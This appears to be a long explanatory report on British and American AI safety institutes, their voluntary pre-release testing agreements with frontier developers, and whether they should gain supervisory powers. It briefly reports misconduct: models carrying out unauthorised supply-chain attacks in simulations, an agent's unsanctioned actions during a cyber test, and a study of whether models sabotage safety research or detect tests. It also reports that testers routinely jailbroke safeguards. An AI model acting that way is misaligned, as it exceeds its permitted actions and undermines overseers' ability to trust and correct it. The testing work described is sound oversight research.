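# Government AI safety institutes and frontier developers: partners or supervisors?

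## What the institutes are and what is in dispute

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own in the same week. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before public release, but they need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. Neither body can demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The dispute is over whether they should have these powers, and what the institutes should become if they do.

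### Frontier models and safety evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Much of the difficulty with these models comes from their generality. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, distinguished frontier AI, which serves many purposes, from conventional tools, which each perform a specific task. One frontier model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about viruses. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability, then test it to see what it has learned. Some of what they find surprises them.

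In a safety evaluation, testers set an AI model tasks and score the results, or they act as attackers and try to prompt it into breaking its restrictions. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, defined evaluations as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then Britain's technology ministry, published the paper. It planned to examine whether a model would help someone mount a cyber-attack or build a weapon, whether it could manipulate people or treat groups unfairly, whether its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, and whether it might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction.

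Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A tester who words the task badly, or gives the model too few tools, may get poor results from a very capable system. DSIT called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and said that the institute would not declare any system "safe".

In 2023 governments were badly placed to judge either the models or the tests run on them. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, and most of that work happened inside the leading AI companies. DSIT wrote that nobody outside could verify the results and that the companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other.

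The companies also lacked knowledge they needed for testing. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would really help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know things that states keep secret, and DSIT argued that only governments could run evaluations of that kind. A proper test therefore needed both the companies' models and the state's secret knowledge, which probably explains much of why ministers first built a body to work with the developers rather than an inspectorate.

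### The founding of the two bodies

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK institute around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier that year. DSIT gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information "on a voluntary basis" between developers, governments and the public.

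The American body began under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, and industry mostly follows its standards by choice. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is now industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. It is to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and assess foreign systems for hidden backdoors. It is also to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would be an odd duty for a supervisor of the companies that make it.

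Other countries copied the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten with similar organisations, including France and Japan.

### What neither body may do

In the UK institute's founding paper, DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, the institute still has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation would change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explained that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety.

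Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The government has not introduced this legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). But it obtained a power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content. It had not used this power by mid-October 2026. The power belongs to the government and gives the institute no right to enter a laboratory or inspect a model.

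The US centre is in the same position. NIST says companies take part in the centre's pre-release testing "on a voluntary basis", and none of the tasks NIST lists for the centre involves issuing orders or imposing penalties.

Testers do not need a developer's permission to assess a model if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download and run it. The US centre has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The argument over access is therefore about closed models, which stay on the developer's own computers, and above all about the weeks before release, when a bad result could still change what the company does.

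### Size, money and place in government

The two bodies have very different budgets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British body, the AI Security Institute, reports its funding as £66 million a year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million, so the ratio may be closer to one-ninth.

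In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the British government confirmed an additional £120 million for the institute. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so it cannot simply be added to the annual figure. The £120 million would fund the US centre for sixteen years at its present rate.

The UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. It had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The US centre reported over 40 completed evaluations in 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The UK count of models and the US count of evaluations are hard to compare, because a single model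 can go through several evaluations. But the US figure suggests that the centre has been active despite its tiny budget.

However, it has lacked stable leadership. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

The UK institute was part of DSIT until the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Andy Burnham's new government broke up that department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for public-sector AI adoption moved there too, so the same department now promotes AI and houses the institute that looks for its dangers. The prime minister could move the institute by announcement because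 no act of Parliament had set it up.

### Five tests of independence

"Partner" and "supervisor" are loose terms, and officials can use either to make themselves look good. In a partnership, the institute and the developer agree on the terms of testing, and the institute's findings are advice. In arm's-length supervision, a public body has its own right of access, decides what to publish and can impose consequences. Five questions show where a given body falls between the two.

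- Who decides on access? A partner tests what the developer offers, when the developer offers it. A supervisor can require the model.
- Who controls the published text? A partner negotiates over what the public may read. A supervisor may have to protect trade secrets, but it makes the final decision itself.
- What follows a bad finding? The developer of a model can thank a partner for its advice and release the model anyway. A supervisor can order changes, impose a fine or forbid the release.
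- Where do money and staff come from? The closer a body's dependence on the firms for funds, equipment or recruits, the harder it is to keep them at arm's length.
- Whom does the body answer to? A partner has to keep the developer content enough to come back. A supervisor answers to ministers, legislators and courts for how it uses its powers.

A medicines regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, is a useful contrast because it is clearly a supervisor. A company that wants to sell a new drug must submit its trial results and wait for approval.

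| Test | UK institute | US centre | Medicines regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access? | The developer, for closed models before release | The developer, for closed models before release | The law: without the data, the company gets no licence |
| Who controls the published text? | The institute, within whatever terms it has agreed with the developer | The centre and its superiors, within any agreed terms; it had stopped publishing reports by August 2026 | The regulator, within the law on trade secrets |
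| What follows a bad finding? | Advice to the developer and to ministers | Advice to the developer and to other agencies | Refusal, restriction or withdrawal of the licence |
| Where do money and staff come from? | Taxes; several leading figures came from frontier developers | Taxes, at $10 million a year | Taxes and compulsory industry fees; its own scientific staff |
| Whom does it answer to? | Cabinet Office ministers and the prime minister; MPs question it | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House; Congress questions it | Ministers or the president, the legislature and the courts |

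Both institutes are partners rather than supervisors in the two respects that matter most, access to models and the consequences of their findings. A body that cannot get access to a model has nothing to publish, and one that cannot act on a finding has to persuade the developer to act. MeriTalk quotes the US centre's own description of what its collaborations achieve, which includes "driving voluntary product improvements". A medicines regulator does not have to rely on companies making improvements voluntarily.

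Judged crudely by funding, the AI institutes look more independent than the Food and Drug Administration, because taxpayers fund both institutes, while the FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992. But those fees are compulsory, so a company cannot withhold them to punish an unwelcome decision, whereas a frontier developer can withhold a model. If the institutes depend on industry, they depend on it for access, and perhaps for staff. Jade Leung, whose promotion the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from elsewhere would be hard, because few people outside the companies have worked on these systems at full scale. The recruits take a pay cut to join, which is slight evidence against the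 suspicion that they are there to please their old employers.

The UK institute does better on accountability than the US centre. On 13 October 2026 it gave evidence to MPs alongside senior officials, after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had faced questions about how they work with it, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In late November the institute wrote directly to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The US centre's reporting lines are less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others hope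 that the president's attention will bring it prominence and money.

### The three positions

Supporters of partnership want the institutes to keep testing by agreement, because they expect developers to show more to a trusted adviser than to an inspector. Supporters of supervision backed by law want a public body with the right to examine models and the power to hold back a release, because companies can withdraw voluntary cooperation. Supporters of the security-agency view want the institutes to serve national security first, working closely with defence and intelligence agencies on cyber-attacks, weapons and foreign AI.

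The British government has leaned towards partnership. When a peer asked in 2025 whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). That answer fits an AI tool in a hospital or a bank better than a model still inside a laboratory, where no existing regulator monitors it. Ministers have since become more guarded. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the chair of the Commons committee in September that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. The committee backed statutory powers two months later.

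The security-agency view can fall anywhere between the other two, because a government could give a security agency the legal right to seize any model or only let it request access. The US centre already has much of the security mission, and its listed tasks include working with the Defense Department and the intelligence community, but it still has to ask developers for access to their models.

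## How developers give institutes access to their models

The institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with very different commitments. Some concern testing, while the best-publicised British ones are mostly about AI in public services, data centres and scientific research, with a sentence or two on safety. Outsiders will find little in any of them about how many days testers get or whether they see a model with its safeguards switched off.

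### The testing agreements

Voluntary testing began with the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The commitment was political, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring it. In 2024 the British and American governments agreed to develop tests together. The US Department of Commerce, in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, described this as "following through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit".

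By June 2024 the UK institute had tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its US counterpart. The public learned almost nothing about how the testing was done. A forum post from the time, titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, guessed that the testers had received "maximally shallow access", on the grounds that Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence for this, but outsiders had little else to go on.

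The first formal American agreements came on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding giving the US institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. In return, the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement contained no definition of a "major" model and no minimum period of access.

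The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, found two other gaps in the 2024 agreements. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The US centre has since narrowed the gap in coverage. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not explain what had changed. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, which suggests that the public will see less of the results.

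The US and British governments also agreed, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, to advance the partnership between their institutes, work towards best practices in measuring AI models and exchange staff. The agreement may help each institute learn from the other's tests, but it doesn't give either one a right to access a developer's model.

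### The British memoranda

During 2025 DSIT signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only the one with Google DeepMind promises the UK institute access to models, so the other two are not British equivalents of the American testing agreements.

Anthropic's memorandum came first, in February. The main project in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is to explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. Only one clause covers the UK institute. In it, the parties agree to continue a research collaboration through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute.

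OpenAI's memorandum followed in July and is vaguer still. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns the use of AI across government and business, and OpenAI's possible role in building data centres. On safety, the parties agreed that their cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with the institute, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information, but the terms don't require OpenAI to do any of this.

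Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not require access before release or define "priority". Most of the document covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of the Gemini chatbot based on England's national curriculum, and early use of Google's scientific tools by British researchers. DSIT was therefore discussing products with the company in the same document that secured access to test its models. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for government contracts.

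Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum with the institute, which Isaac and Larter (2025) announced the same day in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. It covers joint work on monitoring models' written reasoning, studying AI's social and emotional effects, and simulating how AI might change work. The company promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas for this research. Isaac and Larter also wrote that the company had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, two years before it signed either document. Testing in Britain thus depends mainly on working partnerships between the institute and each company. The broad memoranda mention these partnerships but do not set out their terms.

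| Agreement | What it provides on access to models | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | "Major new models", before and after release | Testing and safety research |
| UK government with Anthropic, February 2025 | Nothing specific; research collaboration continues | AI in public services |
| UK government with OpenAI, July 2025 | Nothing specific; possible sharing of technical information | AI adoption and data centres |
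| UK government with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access", with no timing stated | Public services, science and security |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | National security testing |

### One test from notice to publication

In one example of this access, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They published a technical report under their names at the time, US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

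A test starts when the developer tells an institute that a new model is coming. Only the developer knows its own schedule, so it controls this step almost completely. NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives no date for Anthropic's notice or for the start of testing.

The developer then decides what kind of access to give. The simplest is the ordinary interface, through which testers send the model text and read its replies. The developer can also supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see abilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The developer can let testers read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The deepest access would be to the model's weights, which would also let testers alter the model.

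To test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes built software that turned the model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The software sent the model a description of a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps, and none of it required access to the model's weights.

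The length of the testing period is not public. US AISI and UK AISI wrote only of "a limited period of access". In that time, their staff ran trial versions of the tests, looked for faults that might be limiting the model's performance, adjusted the prompts and virtual computers, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed the results. They warned that after release, users would probably find better techniques and more thorough ways around the safeguards. More time and money would have made the conclusions more robust. A developer that grants only a short period of access therefore limits how much testers can find, intentionally or not.

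The results were mixed. In the American tests, Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best of three comparison models, which solved 35%. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Claude solved 36% of the challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, and the best comparison model solved 29%. In an American test of how well models could improve other AI models, Claude achieved 57% of the best improvement made by humans, and the best comparison model achieved 48%. NIST cautioned that some of the smaller differences might be within the margin of error.

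Private challenges are less likely to have answers in a model's training data, but they also make the test harder for outsiders to check.

Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on most categories of a public set of biology research questions. When the American testers gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did better than the experts on questions about those sequences. Testers who hadn't given it the software would have missed this.

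The findings on safeguards were worse for Anthropic. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British testers found they could "routinely" get past the version of the safeguards they tested. NIST noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections around a model.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before release, and Anthropic alone decided what to do next. The institutes had stated that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, so they had not formally advised for or against release. NIST's summary lists no changes that Anthropic made in response to the findings. Developers have fixed flaws after other government tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens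 of vulnerabilities before release. But the public usually cannot match specific findings to fixes.

The developer also writes the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic wrote in the introduction to its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that both institutes had tested the model before deployment, as part of its "continued effort to partner with external experts". The introduction gives no results, so someone who read only that far would not learn that the institutes had got around the model's safeguards.

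The institutes published their own report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, so anyone deciding in October whether to use the model had to do so without it. The UK institute withheld all its biology findings, and the report included only the American ones. The UK institute did not explain why in the summary, though there are good reasons not to publish instructions for misusing biology.

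### The o1 test and the choice of version

The institutes repeated the exercise for OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. They again had "a limited period of pre-deployment access" (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) and shared initial findings with OpenAI before release. This time they covered biology, cyber-attacks and software development, but not safeguards, because the version they received lacked the full set of protections planned for the public one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

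The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, a serious handicap in tests that require a model to operate a computer. The testers rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, then ran all the tests. Some problems remained, so they made more changes and ran all the tests again.

The scores for o1 are hard to interpret. On the 40 public cybersecurity challenges, it solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. But on the easiest level of British challenges included in the report's main findings, it solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best earlier model. o1 may have been worse at simple tasks, or it may have repeatedly had trouble using its tools. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that a version better adapted to tool use might have scored higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims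 about other versions.

A developer chooses which snapshot of a model to give an institute before release, and may keep training or adjusting the model while the institute works. This substantially limits what pre-release access can achieve. An early snapshot leaves more time to act on findings but resembles the product less closely than a late one. Institutes can have both the extra time and the closer match only if the developer gives them access twice.

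The American test also drew on government expertise that a private tester might lack. Government specialists read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were and what the model's performance might mean for actual attacks. They came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones.

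OpenAI's system card contained little of this. OpenAI wrote that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model and that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

### Testing in 2026

Early tests mostly measured what models could do, but in April 2026 the UK institute published a detailed study of what models would choose to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues put each of four models in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and looked for signs that it would sabotage safety research. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

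The testers chose this setting because developers increasingly use their own models to do research, and a model that quietly spoiled safety work could damage the methods meant to keep later models under control. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. If a model can, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Access to the chain of thought matters a great deal for this kind of test. If a model writes faulty code for a safety experiment, the code alone may not show whether the model made a mistake or spoiled the experiment on purpose. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but it gave the testers a kind of evidence about Anthropic's models that they lacked for OpenAI's. The difference in access came from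 the companies, and it makes any comparison between their models less even.

The institute took longer to publish than in 2024. Its paper appeared about five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Developers have also given the institutes deeper access for testing safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers deep access to their systems so that the testers could attack the safeguards and help strengthen them. In the United States, NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply the centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. When a model refuses to help with a cyber-attack, testers learn only that its refusals work that day, not whether it could have helped. That ability matters because someone may later get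 around the refusals or steal the weights.

Evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part in the centre's tests, and a specialist group called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The public sees few of the results because the centre had stopped publishing reports by August.

The UK's AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal, including findings that may be unwelcome to developers. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in cyber-attack ability, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, although the network had no active defences. In September 2026 the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain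 attack compromises software or a service that the real target relies on.

Developers have their own reasons to be careful about deep access. A company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed has to trust the institute to contain it. The institute has published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do.

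That same autumn, access was in doubt. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold further models.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government added a second route to pre-release access in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns only cyber-attacks. Trump told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

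He also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

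The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the wording. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which could be well before the public release. In exchange, the government is to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web. Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". In the version he signed, he stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

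A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers stayed out, and that even a full review might be too short to identify the risks. It also warned that officials may ask participating companies probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. A government that collects sensitive details about many models also becomes a more attractive target for hackers.

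Lawyers have been less sure that these arrangements will remain voluntary in practice. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients that the review periods and the category of trusted partners could become "de facto compliance expectations". This prediction is reasonable, because a company that wants government contracts or good relations with the White House may find it awkward to be the only one that refuses. The administration has also gone beyond invitations. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities.

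The US centre has only a small role in this scheme. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work, and they consult the commerce secretary through the head of NIST. Trump's order does not mention the centre by name. A developer could therefore give the NSA access to a model under the order and the centre access under a separate agreement, each with its own testers, terms and deadlines.

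### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

The White House did not release its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that it also had not disclosed the measures it would use or when companies would start taking part. Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of test tasks would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. It is less clear why the start date or each side's duties should be secret.

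Two months later, on 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), in which Mingyan Liu objected that the order contained no public definition of a covered frontier model and that there was no published standard for how companies become trusted partners. Liu also criticised letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, because nobody outside could catch errors. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres serve as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for partners, while the government keeps the final decision.

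The framework offers developers early contact with security agencies on terms the public cannot inspect. If one company gave the NSA a month with a model and another gave it an afternoon, outsiders might not find out.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Trump posted the two-page text on social media, whereas the text of the August framework is not public.

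Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyber-attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They also agreed to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should both check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

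The accord could improve safety inside the companies, but it does little for the government institutes. None of these steps requires a company to show a model to the US centre before or after release, and a private auditor could fill the external role. The signatories also differ from the companies in the centre's announced testing agreements. Microsoft agreed to testing in May but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not in NIST's announcements of August 2024 or May 2026.

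The accord also has no stated penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

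The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that can sometimes pursue a company for breaking its public promises.

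## The case for partnership

British ministers have made the fullest case for voluntary testing, because Parliament keeps asking them why they built a well-funded testing body and gave it no powers. They argue that existing regulators can police most uses of AI, so Britain doesn't need a general AI regulator. They also argue that testers who rely on consent learn more, and get more flaws fixed, than inspectors would. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The institutes and the developers make overlapping arguments.

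### Regulating AI where people use it

One model can screen job applicants, summarise a patient's notes and write a school newsletter. The harm it might do depends on the task, and so does the knowledge a regulator needs to recognise that harm. A body that enforces equality law knows how to recognise unlawful discrimination in hiring, which a laboratory of computer scientists may miss.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, set out this view at length on 25 February 2026 in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he compared AI to statistics, another general-purpose way of analysing data. A company has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or linear regression, a much older and simpler technique. Data protection and equality law already apply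 to both.

Baroness Chakrabarti objected that Britain requires approval before a company sells a medicine but has no such system for AI. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". Regulators would mostly enforce the law after release, while the institute worked with developers beforehand to understand and reduce the risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

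In this scheme, the institute advises the bodies that do have powers. Narayan's example was Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces online safety law and often hears from the institute.

Ministers are willing to legislate once they can name a specific harm. When they found that the Online Safety Act did not cover AI chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live web, they asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. They also wanted a separate criminal liability for developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material.

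Chakrabarti also asked which regulators could block an AI system because of risks identified in advance. Narayan's main example was legal conditions on automated decision-making, which would do nothing about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan repeated the government's position that regulators should oversee "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use, then described the institute's work with AI companies. A model built for hacking presumably falls outside that majority, so ministers need a further argument for why the institute, which looks for these rarer dangers, shouldn't be able to demand a model.

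### What companies tell a body that cannot punish them

That further argument is mostly that developers will be more candid with testers who can't penalise them. Suppose a developer's engineers discover, three weeks before a launch, that their new model gives useful hacking advice if the user pretends to be setting a school exercise. If government testers can only advise, the company risks little by telling them, and they may have seen a similar flaw in a rival's model. If the testers can delay the launch or impose a fine, any email the engineers send them could become evidence, so the company's lawyers will want to read it first. The company would still hand over whatever the law required, but it would have a reason to share nothing more.

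Much of what helps a tester is hard to list in a law, such as an engineer's hunch about a weak safeguard or an unfinished version of the model. In a written answer in March, Narayan told MPs that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Developers get free expert help in return. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

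The US centre inherited a similar bargain from NIST. Because most companies can ignore NIST's standards, the agency has to write ones that engineers find useful. The companies' engineers can help write them without worrying that the standards will later be used to bring charges against their employer. The UK institute has had similar success with Inspect, its free software for running AI tests. No law requires its use, but several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

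The developers had a chance to defend these arrangements at the Commons hearing on 13 October. According to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), they sent senior policy staff, who followed a panel that included former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed some questions MPs might ask the companies, including whether the law should require testing before release and whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said after the hearing that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules. Byrne wants new rules and is hardly a neutral reporter, but if he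 is right about the disagreement, partnership is not the industry's agreed position.

Individual developers do speak warmly of working with the institutes. Ten months before he appeared for Google DeepMind, Owen Larter co-wrote the company's announcement of a research partnership with the UK institute. OpenAI describes its work with the US centre as a "voluntary collaboration".

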